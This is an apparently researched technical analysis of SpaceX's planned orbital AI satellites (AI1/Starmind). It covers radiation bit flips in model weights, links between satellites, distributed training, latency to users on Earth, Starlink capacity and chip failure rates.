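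The ground NVL72 draws 156, 187 or 227 kilowatts, depending on its setting, according to Voltgrid News. The orbital version's power draw is undisclosed. If it is similar, the August version of AI1, with average power of 175 kilowatts, could run it continuously only at the lowest setting.

### Can an AI model tolerate flipped bits?

Musk argued in a February 2026 interview that a few flipped bits don't matter in a model with trillions of parameters, and that conventional software is much more sensitive to them. Most flips are harmless to a model, but rare ones can ruin it.

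A bit's position determines how much harm a flip does. In a 2003 Belgian election, a candidate received 4,096 extra votes. Virginia Tech's *Researchers see potential benefits, astronomical challenges for orbital data centers* (2026) attributes the error to radiation that flipped one bit in a voting computer. That bit was the thirteenth from the right in the binary vote count, a position worth 4,096. A flip in the last bit would have changed the count by one vote, and probably nobody would have noticed.

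The parameters of a language model are mostly small numbers, such as 0.02. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores each number using one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent that sets its size, and seven for its digits. The table shows what happens to 0.02 when one of these bits flips.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.0201 |
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | Practically 0 |
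| Highest exponent bit | About 7 × 10³⁶ |

Fifteen of the 16 possible flips leave the parameter between −0.02 and 0.32, which would rarely matter among trillions of others. The other flip makes the parameter so large that it overwhelms every number it is combined with, and the model produces nonsense until the computer reloads it. If flips are random and nothing corrects them, about one in 16 will do this, so even a few flips could make the model fail.

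The 4-bit format behind Kyber Galaxy's advertised speed limits the damage from bit flips. Its numbers can't exceed 6, so a flip in one of them can only replace one small value with another. But each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale that multiplies them all, and flipping the scale's highest exponent bit can make the whole group 256 times too large or too small. That bit is only one of the 72 that store the group, so dangerous flips are rarer than in BF16. They are also usually less extreme.

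Experiments have found the same mix of robustness and fragility. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) deliberately flipped bits in an Nvidia graphics card's memory. One flip in the exponent of a single parameter cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one particular parameter to zero could stop a language model with billions of parameters from writing sensible text, whereas removing thousands of other unusually large parameters did little harm. Both teams looked for the most damaging changes, but radiation hits bits at random and would usually miss these weak points.

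Hardware faults can also disrupt training less obviously, through errors that go undetected. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy computers with ones that made such errors because of real hardware faults. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to a different final model and sometimes caused sudden jumps in the model's error on the training data.

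For Starmind's inference work, error-correcting memory should fix most single-bit flips in the parameters, including the dangerous ones. Software can also find the worst errors with little computation by checking for impossibly large numbers. Musk's argument is a good reason not to worry about every silent error, but Starmind still needs error correction.

### How much would protection slow the satellite?

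Lee objects that repeatedly correcting errors will make computing in orbit less efficient than on the ground. Engadget takes this to mean that radiation is more likely to make Starmind inefficient than to make it fail. The loss of efficiency depends on how the errors are corrected.

Lin and colleagues found that turning on error-correcting memory slowed AI inference by up to 10 percent on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. But data centers on the ground use it too, so it doesn't put Starmind at much of a disadvantage. Memory needs more frequent corrections in orbit, but each takes so little time that even a thousand a second would hardly slow the computer.

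Restarts would take more time. If each uncorrectable memory error stopped the whole computer for ten minutes, the satellite would lose 0.5 percent of its working time at one error every 36 hours, the rate from Google's test. It would lose about 4 percent at one error every four hours, the rate if errors rise in proportion to Rubin's larger memory.

The table compares the methods, assuming the satellite would otherwise be busy all the time. Some apply only in the South Atlantic Anomaly, where most silent errors probably occur and the satellite spends 5% of its time.

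| Method | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Extra row in matrices of 1,000 rows | About 0.1%, plus the time to add up columns |
| Ten-minute restart after each uncorrectable memory error | 0.5 to 4% |
| Running everything twice, only in the anomaly | 2.5% |
| Stopping work in the anomaly | 5% |
| Running everything twice, all the time | 50% |
| Running everything three times, all the time | 67% |

Lee's objection is therefore serious if customers need the operator to check every answer by running it again, which would at least double the computing needed for each one. The objection is much weaker for a chatbot, because an operator could leave ordinary conversations unchecked, run payment approvals twice, and lose only a few percent of the satellite's output to radiation.

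Training a large model across many satellites would be much harder, because one failure can stop the whole run. Google's rates imply that a thousand satellites would have an uncorrectable memory error every two minutes between them. If each error stopped all of them for ten minutes, they would almost never do any work. The software would have to isolate the faulty satellite and let the others continue.

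## Can chips in different satellites work as one computer?

The 72 AI chips inside one AI1 can work as one computer because they sit within about a meter of each other and share very fast connections. Chips in different satellites can share only some jobs, depending on how much data they have to exchange and how often.

### Why AI chips exchange data

Operators split a large model across many chips because one chip doesn't have enough memory to hold it. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 560 gigabytes even in the 4-bit format used for Kyber Galaxy's advertised speed, while a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory.

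Such a model has layers, often around 100, that process the text one after another. If several chips share a layer, each calculates part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can start. They typically do this twice per layer, or about 200 times per token. At 100 tokens a second, the chips exchange data about 20,000 times a second.

Training requires these exchanges too, and adds a much larger one. To speed up training, an operator gives each rack a copy of the model and different text to train it on. After each batch of text, every rack computes a small change to each parameter. The racks then average their changes to keep the copies identical, a step called an all-reduce. For a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the changes from each rack total 2 terabytes. Training on 15 trillion tokens, 60 million at a time, takes 250,000 all-reduces. In inference,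 racks that serve different users don't need to exchange anything.

### Delay and bandwidth

Complaints about latency between satellites usually combine two limits, delay and bandwidth. Better equipment can raise the bandwidth, but the delay can never be shorter than the time light takes to cover the distance. The time needed to send something depends on both:

time = distance ÷ speed of light + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

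The last column of the table gives the delay in ticks of a Rubin chip's clock, at 2.38 billion a second.

| Distance | Example | Delay of light, one way | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Two chips in one rack | 3.3 nanoseconds | 8 |
| 200 m | Neighbors in Google's planned formation | 0.67 microseconds | 1,600 |
| 1,000 km | Neighbors, if 44 satellites share one orbit | 3.3 milliseconds | 8 million |
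| 10,000 km | Satellites almost a quarter of an orbit apart | 33 milliseconds | 80 million |

The Earth blocks any direct beam between satellites in low orbit that are more than about 5,400 kilometers apart, so two satellites 10,000 kilometers apart need at least one other satellite to relay the signal.

Delay matters most for small, frequent messages. When chips split a model layer between them, each exchange carries roughly 16 kilobytes per token. Over a 100-gigabit laser link between satellites 1,000 kilometers apart, a chip needs about one microsecond to send that much data, but the light takes 3,300 microseconds to arrive. Bandwidth matters far more for a training update. Sending 2 terabytes over the same link takes 160 seconds, so the delay makes no practical difference.

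### Sharing one update of a trillion-parameter model

In Nvidia's Rubin systems, NVLink switches connect the 72 chips in each rack, and Ethernet switches connect the racks to each other. Nvidia puts NVLink's bandwidth at 3.6 terabytes a second per chip, counting both directions. The table gives the bandwidth in one direction and the time to send the 2-terabyte update once over a single link.

| Link | Gigabits per second, each way | Time to send 2 terabytes |
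|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one Rubin chip | 14,400 | 1.1 seconds |
| Google's target for a link between satellites | About 10,000 | 1.6 seconds |
| Data-center network cable | 800 | 20 seconds |
| Google's bench test of a laser link | 800 | 20 seconds |
| Starlink laser | 100 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| AI1 laser | Not announced | – |

SpaceX's page calls AI1's laser links "high-speed" and "high-bandwidth" without giving a data rate.

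AI1 would carry all 72 coupled chips on a single satellite. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* says that nobody can yet reproduce NVLink's tight coupling in orbit. That is true between satellites, but NVLink doesn't extend beyond the rack in an NVL72 on the ground either. A link between satellites is therefore more fairly compared with the network cable between racks, which is 8 times as fast as a Starlink laser.

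The larger difference is in the number of links. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology assumes 72 cables per rack on the ground and four to six lasers per satellite. With four Starlink lasers, a satellite would have less than a hundredth of the rack's total bandwidth.

Suppose a thousand satellites train a trillion-parameter model, each with its own copy, on batches of 60 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each satellite did useful work at half the speed van Berkel gives for a modern rack, it would need 1.4 seconds to process its share of a batch. In the usual form of all-reduce, each satellite must then send about twice the size of the update, or 4 terabytes. Four Starlink lasers would need 80 seconds for this, so the chips would be computing less than 2 percent of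 the time. Racks on the ground with 72 cables each would need 0.6 seconds, and much of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing.

Van Berkel's result is worse. In a model of 8,000 satellites, training is 100 to 1,000 times slower than on 8,000 racks on the ground, partly because van Berkel assumes batches of one million tokens, which leave each satellite very little to compute between exchanges. Van Berkel also estimates that training would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground, but calls the model crude and the cost estimate a rough indication. Even in the more generous example above, though, ordinary training over Starlink's current lasers is unworkable.

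At the same speed, a single satellite working alone would need more than 11 years to train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but it would probably last only about five.

### SpaceX's answer: one satellite per job

SpaceX avoids the problem by running each job inside one satellite and using the lasers only to send the results. NVIDIA presents Kyber Galaxy as a machine for taking over inference work from computers on the ground and for analyzing images and other data from satellites.

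The results are far smaller than a training update. At the 0.213 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimate, an AI1 using 120 kilowatts would produce about 560,000 tokens a second. That is a little over 2 megabytes of text a second, or 0.02 percent of what one Starlink laser can carry. Addresses and encryption would multiply this several times, but text would still use only a small fraction of the laser's capacity. Video would need much more.

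Memory is the next limit. Seventy-two Rubins have a total of 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would fill less than 3 percent of that, and a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill about a quarter. The leading American labs don't publish the sizes of their models, but only an enormous model would be too big to fit.

Conversations take up much of the remaining memory. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a 32,000-token prompt produces a 12.6-gigabyte cache for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. At that rate, one NVL72 could hold about 1,600 such conversations at once, but only about 50 with a million tokens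 each. Many newer models store less per token, and a satellite could move idle conversations to slower memory.

Van Berkel and Forethought both think inference on single satellites is feasible, and The Decoder expects it to work sooner than training. Single-satellite inference needs no new communication technology, only a rack that works in space roughly as it does on the ground. None of the three has measured a rack in orbit.

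### Jobs that outgrow one satellite

An operator may still want to use several satellites for one model, because the model is too large for one satellite or because some chips would otherwise be idle. Troch and colleagues studied two ways to do this, assuming each satellite carries one NVL72-type rack.

One satellite can read the prompt and another can write the answer. These two stages use chips differently, so data centers on the ground often run them on separate machines. The first satellite sends its KV cache to the second once per request. For the 32,000-token prompt, this takes about one second at 100 gigabits a second and 0.13 seconds at 800. Moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 3.3 milliseconds. Troch and colleagues found that the transfer makes up 24 to 31 percent of the wait for the first token at the lower speed. At the higher speed, it falls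 to between 4 and 6 percent, which is close to the figure on the ground.

The other method splits every layer. In many large models, each layer has a part that relates tokens to each other and a set of specialized parts called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. If the first part and the experts are on different satellites, data must make a round trip between them for every layer of every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so at a distance of 100 kilometers, the signals' travel time at the speed of light alone adds up to 63 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 16 tokens a second. If each token is to take 10 milliseconds, with only a tenth of that spent on communication, the satellites would have to fly within about 1 to 3 kilometers of each other, depending on the model.

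Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation leaves out delays in the equipment at each end. Van Berkel assumes a delay of 20 microseconds for each link between satellites. Generating one token with Qwen3-235B takes 188 one-way trips, so these delays add up to 3.8 milliseconds, almost four times the allowance, however close the satellites are.

A model too large for one satellite could instead be split between two layers, with the first half on one satellite and the second half on another. The data then makes only one round trip per token. At 1,000 kilometers this adds 6.7 milliseconds, so a user who would have received 100 tokens a second gets about 60. While the data is in transit, the chips can work on other users' tokens.

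| Job shared between satellites | Data per exchange | How often | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on one, writing on another | 3 to 13 GB | Once per request | Bandwidth |
| Half the layers on each | About 16 KB per token | Twice per token | Delay, but tolerable |
| Every layer split | About 16 KB per token | About 200 times per token | Delay |
| Training, one copy per satellite | 4 TB | Once per batch | Bandwidth |

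AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may also need access to large amounts of data. A coding agent may need a company's whole code base, and a research agent may search an archive of many terabytes. Copying 100 terabytes to a satellite over one 100-gigabit-per-second link would take more than two hours, and the satellite would need enough storage to hold it. If other people keep changing the original data, the copy would also need updating.

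The operator could leave the data on Earth and send up only what the agent requests. Each request would then add a round trip to the ground, and Troch and colleagues note that the transfers also use energy and link capacity. They recommend keeping the model and its most-used tools close together. Li and colleagues expect satellites and ground computers to split the work, with long-term storage and training staying on the ground. Starmind therefore suits an agent that thinks for a long time about a small amount of data better than one that constantly looks things up.

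### Google's formation of 81 satellites

Google wants to fly satellites close enough together to work like racks in one building. An example formation for its plan, Project Suncatcher, has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, at an average altitude of 650 kilometers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that the distance between neighbors would vary between about 100 and 200 meters during each orbit.

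Shorter distances between satellites allow more bandwidth because laser beams spread as they travel. After 5,000 kilometers, a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is about 190 meters wide, so a receiving telescope of the same size catches only around a millionth of a watt. The fast optical equipment used in data centers needs hundreds of times as much. Halving the distance quadruples the power received, until the telescope catches nearly the whole beam. At very short range, several beams can also fit in the space of one. Google calculates that four would fit at 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters.

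In a laboratory test, Google sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap, using off-the-shelf parts. That matches a data-center cable but is less than a tenth of the 10,000 gigabits a second that Google says each link would need. In the thousand-satellite training example, four lasers at the test speed would need 10 seconds for each exchange, and the chips would compute about 13 percent of the time. At the target speed, each exchange would take 0.8 seconds, and training would become practical. The test also didn't involve aiming at a moving satellite. Google calculates that the beam of a 5-kilometer link must be aimed to within about one microradian, or 5 millimeters at the far end, and notes that existing laser terminals can point that precisely.

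In theory, the satellites can stay in formation without using their thrusters. Each follows a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits take the same time. Seen from the center of the formation, the other satellites move along ellipses twice as long as they are high. The formation changes shape twice per orbit and returns to its starting arrangement. Neighbors drift past each other at around 20 centimeters a second.

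The Earth's equatorial bulge disturbs this pattern. Google found that a tiny change in the shape of the ellipses reduces the drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which small thrusters can correct. Differences in air resistance would also need correcting. Google proposes to control the formation with the help of machine learning.

A full-size cluster would be harder to run as one computer. The Decoder estimates that matching a one-gigawatt data center would take about 10,000 satellites. At Google's spacing, they would fill a disk about 22 kilometers across, and satellites at the edge would need velocity corrections of up to about 33 meters per second a year just to counter the effect of Earth's equatorial bulge. Van Berkel, who considers 8,000 satellites, counts 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams that must stay on target, and expects delays to build up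 as messages pass through many satellites.

AI1 is also too big for Google's spacing. Its wings are 70 meters across and would lie in the plane of the formation, so two satellites 100 meters apart could have only 30 meters between their wingtips. SpaceX would have to space the satellites farther apart, though even at 300 meters, light would take only one microsecond to travel between them.

High bandwidth alone doesn't require such a tight formation. Google calculates that a 10-centimeter telescope could carry 24 data-center channels, or almost 10,000 gigabits a second, over distances up to about 300 kilometers. Around 150 satellites spaced evenly along one orbit would be that close to their neighbors. SpaceX could make its satellites much better at training by improving their lasers, without flying them in formation. Nobody has shown such a link in orbit, and Troch and colleagues doubt that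 even 800 gigabits a second is realistic over long distances. They suggest that radio might be easier to aim over very short distances, and cite a ground test that sent 221 gigabits a second over 500 meters.

A SpaceX rocket launched Google's Project Suncatcher prototype, a satellite with four TPUs, on October 1 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). At the end of the month, Google announced the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The mission tests how well the chips withstand launch, heat and radiation. With only one satellite, it can't test formation flying or a laser link between two Suncatcher satellites.

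### Training that communicates rarely

Another approach is to use a training method that needs less communication. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each copy of the model trains alone for many batches, often a hundred or more. The copies then combine what they have learned and continue training from a common version.

Later results have been encouraging. In *Streaming DiLoCo with Overlapping Communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues shared the parameters a few at a time while training continued, and compressed each shared number to 4 bits. They trained models with billions of parameters to similar quality using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants in different places trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It performed about as well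 as models trained in one place with similar amounts of computing.

If the thousand satellites used these methods and exchanged updates after every 100 batches, they would compute for 144 seconds and then exchange data for 80, even with today's Starlink lasers. They would be computing 64 percent of the time instead of less than 2 percent. Compressing the updates to 4 bits would raise that to 88 percent.

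Van Berkel writes that there are "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce". DiLoCo still uses all-reduce, but a hundred times less often, which removes most of the bandwidth problem. Van Berkel's conclusion therefore holds only for conventional training.

It is less clear whether the method would work with a thousand copies. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) studied how DiLoCo scales, but with at most eight copies. The copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging more of them tends to lose more of what each has learned. An operator could divide the satellites into a few groups that train independently, but the satellites within each group would need fast links. The largest published models trained with this kind of method also have far fewer than a trillion parameters.

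Reinforcement learning may suit satellites better. In this type of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can account for most of the computing. Satellites could do that part and send the text to a data center on the ground, which would update the model and send back a new version. Sending a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form over one Starlink laser would take 45 seconds. The startup Prime Intellect divided the work similarly in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on computers scattered around the world.

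Most research on training in satellite networks is about coping with scarce power, little memory and intermittent links. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey, covers federated learning, in which each satellite learns from its own data and shares only the updates, and split learning, which divides a model between satellite and ground. Each Starmind satellite would have far more power and memory than these methods are designed for.

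### A data center or "distributed compute"?

Starmind is more accurately described as "distributed LEO compute" (LEO is low Earth orbit) than as an orbital data center, to use the two terms from a headline about such projects in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Each AI1 is a data center of about one rack, and the constellation would link a very large number of them through fairly low-bandwidth connections.

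The difference hardly matters to many customers. Large data centers on the ground also spend much of their time on small, separate jobs, and a chatbot user can't tell whether the next rack is two meters or 44 kilometers away. But the operator of a large data center on the ground can combine thousands of racks for a training run one month and divide them among users the next. SpaceX couldn't do that with AI1 satellites unless it gave them much faster lasers or used training methods in which the satellites rarely exchange data. A gigawatt of Starmind would be less flexible than a gigawatt on the ground, and cost comparisons should account for that.

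Li and colleagues add that links in orbit are available only at certain times, unlike a data center's permanent network. This applies only partly to Starmind, because satellites that follow each other around the same orbit can stay linked all the time. Their links to Starlink would change often, since most Starlink satellites cross the near-polar orbits at an angle, but a short text answer can easily take another route.

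Other designs are more like an ordinary data center. Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central structure, so that cables could replace lasers. One module would have as much computing power as some 330 AI1 satellites, but Forethought notes that nobody has yet attempted the in-space assembly the design requires. Gaalema and colleagues would put 16 megawatts on one long satellite and link its panels with half a meter of copper carrying 800 gigabits a second, the same rate Google reached by laser.

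## How long would users on Earth wait for an answer?

A signal from a user on Earth would take roughly 20 to 95 milliseconds to travel to an AI1 satellite and back, depending mostly on the time of day. The model would usually need several seconds to write its answer.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer with a Starlink dish asks a question. The dish sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite about 550 kilometers up. Lasers carry it from one Starlink satellite to the next until it reaches one near an AI1, which receives it over a final laser link. The answer returns the same way.

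Troch and colleagues assume that the first satellite is 40 degrees above the horizon. At that angle, the radio signal travels about 810 kilometers, which takes 2.7 milliseconds. The final link, up to an AI1 satellite a few hundred kilometers higher, adds about one more millisecond.

Real networks add delay beyond the travel time of light. In June 2025, Starlink measured a median round trip of 25.7 milliseconds for its American customers at peak hours, with fewer than 1 percent of measurements above 55 milliseconds. A Starlink executive quoted in Telecompetitor's *Starlink VP claims significant speed increases* put the worldwide median at about 26. These figures cover the trip from the customer's router to the internet and back, which crosses the gap between ground and satellite four times. Light takes about 11 milliseconds to make those crossings. The other 15 come from processing, cables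 on the ground and waiting for a turn to transmit. A request to an AI1 might avoid some of this delay, but 15 milliseconds is a reasonable allowance.

Most people don't have a Starlink dish, so their requests would first travel over the ordinary internet to a Starlink ground station. A 500-kilometer fiber route would add about 7 milliseconds to the round trip.

Starlink's relay network saves far more time than any of these steps adds. Without a relay network, a satellite has to wait until it passes over a ground station. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) simulated this for satellite images and found that users on the ground waited a median of 14 to 22 minutes, depending on the system.

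### Nearest at dawn and dusk

The dawn-dusk orbit keeps the satellites in sunlight, but also above places where the local time is about 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), at sunset they would form a north-south band passing directly overhead, which would sink below the western horizon about 90 minutes later. The band would stay in view all the time only at high latitudes.

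At noon on the equator, the nearest such satellite is about a quarter of the way around the Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, that distance is roughly 11,000 kilometers, or 37 milliseconds each way by laser. The times in the table also include the radio legs and the 15-millisecond allowance. They assume that the orbit passes exactly over the poles and that the lasers follow the shortest route.

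| Place and local solar time | Laser path, one way | Laser delay, one way | Whole round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. | A few hundred km | 1 ms | 22 ms |
| London, noon | 4,700 km | 16 ms | 52 ms |
| Equator, 9 a.m. or 3 p.m. | 5,500 km | 18 ms | 57 ms |
| New York, noon | 6,000 km | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| Equator, noon | 11,000 km | 37 ms | 93 ms |

Users would wait as long at midnight as at noon. Those in London and New York would wait less than those at the equator because the orbit passes near the poles, so their requests can take a shorter route over the Arctic. Starlink has fewer satellites there, which may force a detour.

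At van Berkel's figure of 20 microseconds per link, switching across 11 links each way adds less than half a millisecond. A zigzag route would add more: at the equator at noon, a path 30 percent longer than the ideal adds 22 milliseconds. Congestion could add even more, but nobody can measure it yet.

The timing is unfortunate for SpaceX, because office workers use AI mostly in the middle of the day, when the satellites are farthest away.

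The sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March may offer a partial remedy. Only about half of its million satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits. The rest are in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, which cross the tropics at every hour of the day. A user in the tropics at noon could then reach a sunlit satellite overhead. But that satellite would spend about a third of most orbits in the dark, so it would need large batteries or have to pause often. SpaceX's web page describes AI1 only in sun-synchronous orbit.

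Another option is to put AI computers on the relay satellites. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, simulated a network of 640 relay satellites and 20 clusters of computing satellites in dawn-dusk orbit. Text reached users sooner than it did from the clusters when one relay satellite in ten carried a computer, but took much longer when only one in a hundred did.

However, the relay satellites ran out of computing power first. With 5 million simultaneous users, they gave only about 32 percent of users enough speed for a chat, while the dawn-dusk clusters did so for most users. The clusters' real advantage may be larger, because Wang and colleagues calculate a user's speed as if each token had to arrive before the satellite could start the next one. In practice, the satellite sends tokens without waiting for earlier ones to arrive, so a longer path delays the whole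 answer but doesn't slow the stream.

### Compared with the time the model takes

In the benchmark that Troch and colleagues use, the Qwen3-235B model takes about half a second to produce its first token after an 8,000-token prompt and about three seconds after a 32,000-token one. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes another five seconds.

With the shorter prompt, the computer takes 5.5 seconds to produce the whole answer. Even the 93-millisecond trip adds less than 2 percent to that, but it would lengthen the wait for the first word by almost a fifth, which an attentive user might notice. Troch and colleagues consider hundreds of extra milliseconds acceptable in a chat.

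*Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (Singh, 2026) puts the round trip to a data center on the ground at 20 to 30 milliseconds across the United States and 120 to 180 between continents. For a user in the United States, Starmind would be about as fast as a domestic data center around dawn and dusk and 30 or 40 milliseconds slower at noon. A user in a country without large data centers could get a faster response from orbit than from another continent, because light travels almost 1.5 times as fast in a vacuum as in glass fiber, and cables rarely run straight.

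SpaceX's page refers to a "low-latency, sun-synchronous orbit". "Low-latency" is fair by satellite standards, since a relay in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, would take about 520 milliseconds. But a sun-synchronous orbit works against low latency because it doesn't always keep a satellite near every user, as a constellation spread evenly around the Earth at the same altitude would.

### Which uses would notice

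Voice is the most common use for which the trip time matters. People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between speakers. Many voice assistants already take longer than that to recognize that the user has finished, work out a reply and start speaking. At noon on the equator, the trip alone would take nearly half of the 200 milliseconds. The assistant would still work, but it would feel a little slower than one running nearby.

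An AI1 would be too slow for high-speed trading. Trading firms put their computers beside the exchange to react in microseconds, and light takes several thousand microseconds just to reach an AI1 and return. An investor who wants a company report analyzed in a minute wouldn't notice that delay.

Machines that must react quickly should not depend on a satellite either. A robot that corrects its balance 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A car on a highway travels almost 3 meters in 93 milliseconds. But a small onboard computer can handle the quick reactions and request a plan from a larger model in orbit every few seconds.

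Troch and colleagues say the delay for an AI agent depends on how many exchanges with the ground must happen one after another. An agent that makes 200 such calls to tools on the ground during an hour's work would spend 19 seconds waiting for signals to travel at the worst distance, compared with 5 seconds from a data center 25 milliseconds away. The extra 14 seconds would hardly matter. An agent that reads 10,000 small files one at a time would wait more than 15 minutes instead of about 4, but its programmers could avoid most of this delay by requesting many files at once.

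Batch work, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, tolerates any of these delays. Singh scores batch inference 4 out of 5 for tolerance of delay but only 3.2 overall, because the documents start out on Earth and gain nothing from going to space. These scores are Singh's judgments, not measurements. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Philip Johnston of Starcloud says that almost all inference would work in orbit unless it needs an extremely fast response. Johnston is selling such a service, but the numbers support his claim.

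### Could Starlink carry the traffic?

The speed of the chips limits how much data an AI1 can produce. The table gives estimates of this limit for a satellite with 72 chips, starting from the 560,000 text tokens a second calculated earlier. The figures for images and video are rough assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | One satellite | 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 4 bytes per token | 0.02 gigabits/s | 0.2 terabits/s |
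| Writing text, each token sent separately | 200 bytes per token | 0.9 gigabits/s | 9 terabits/s |
| Making images | One 2-megabyte image per chip each second | 1.2 gigabits/s | 12 terabits/s |
| Making video | One 10-megabit stream per chip | 0.7 gigabits/s | 7 terabits/s |
| Watching video | 100 camera streams of 4 megabits per chip | 29 gigabits/s | 290 terabits/s |

Generating video creates less traffic than one might expect because it takes so much computing that each chip can produce few streams. Analyzing video creates the most traffic, which travels up to the satellite.

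Starlink said in 2025 that it had launched about 450 terabits a second of capacity. Ten thousand satellites making images would need 12 terabits a second, less than 3 percent of that. Starlink's laser network could also carry this traffic, which would fill 120 links of 100 gigabits a second each. A request that crosses 11 links uses capacity on all of them, which raises the total to about 130 terabits a second. SpaceX's application described the network as "petabit" (1,000 terabits), according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

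The ground stations seem to have less spare capacity. Starlink had about 1,500 antennas at its American sites in 2025. If each receives 10 to 20 gigabits a second, together they can handle 15 to 30 terabits a second, and Starlink's internet customers already use part of that. If all the users were in the United States and none had a dish, images from 10,000 AI satellites could take up 40 to 80 percent of the total capacity, while efficiently packed text would take about 1 percent.

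Processing video sent from Earth would be a poor fit because it would need almost two thirds of Starlink's 2025 capacity, mostly for uploads, where the network has less capacity. Each of Starlink's planned V3 satellites is designed to send over 1,000 gigabits a second down to customers but receive only a little over 200 from them.

A full constellation of a million satellites would multiply these figures by 100. Starlink could still carry the text, at about 20 terabits a second, but images would need 1,200 terabits a second, well over twice its 2025 capacity. Starlink projects that each Starship launch of V3 satellites will add 60 terabits a second, so 20 launches would in theory supply enough for the images. But much of the new capacity would be over oceans at any moment, and SpaceX would also need more ground stations.

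An AI1 would also have to keep switching its laser link from one Starlink satellite to the next. A laser with a range of 2,000 kilometers could follow a crossing Starlink satellite for only about 5 to 12 minutes. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* gives 30 seconds as a typical time for a commercial laser terminal to establish a link. With a single laser pointed at Starlink, an AI1 would therefore be cut off 4 to 10 percent of the time. To avoid these interruptions, a second laser could connect to the next satellite before the first disconnects, or the AI1 could send its data through a neighboring satellite.

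### What the backup radio is for

An AI1 also has a radio that can reach the ground directly, but SpaceX is not allowed to use it to deliver answers. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the FCC's order permits its use only for backup and emergency control, at 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellite.

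For a single satellite, this restriction comes from regulation, not physics. A 500-megahertz band can carry perhaps 2 gigabits a second, plenty for one AI1 generating text. But thousands of satellites sending at once in the same band would interfere with each other and with other operators. Viasat objected on these grounds, and SpaceX replied that it would turn on a satellite's radio only while restoring that satellite's laser links.

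The order also gives SpaceX no protection from other operators' interference, and SpaceX must stop transmitting immediately if its own signals cause documented harm, so it could not promise customers a reliable service on those terms.

Radio is better than a laser in an emergency because its beam can be much wider. A satellite that has lost its orientation can't aim a laser at another satellite thousands of kilometers away, but a broad radio beam may still reach it with a command to restart, steady itself or leave orbit. If an AI1 lost all its lasers, its operators could still control it by radio, but the satellite couldn't serve customers.

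## What happens when parts fail and nobody can repair them?

Parts fail in data centers on Earth all the time. A technician replaces a bad cable, a worn pump or a server with a dead chip, and the machines around it keep running. Nobody can do this for an AI1, so a broken part stays broken for the rest of the satellite's life.

The usual failure figures for AI chips come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024. Forethought counts 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. This count is too high, because Meta's breakdown of the 419 includes 54 software bugs. The breakdown also lists 148 faulty chips and 72 failures of the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Together, these two groups amount to about 9 percent of the chips per year, which is the rate Forethought uses.

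This rate could be too high for Starmind, because some chips that stop a training run work again after a reset. It could also be too low, because Rubin is two generations newer than the H100 and has four times as many transistors and more than three times as much memory that could fail. Nvidia has not published a failure rate for Rubin. Forethought describes its 9 percent as covering latch-up and mechanical faults in orbit, but the number is Meta's rate on the ground, so it includes no allowance for space.

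### How many of 72 chips would last five years?

If 9 percent of the working chips fail each year, 0.91⁵ of the original chips, or 62 percent, still work after five years. For a satellite that starts with 72 chips, that is about 45. Chance would make the number vary between about 37 and 53 on most satellites.

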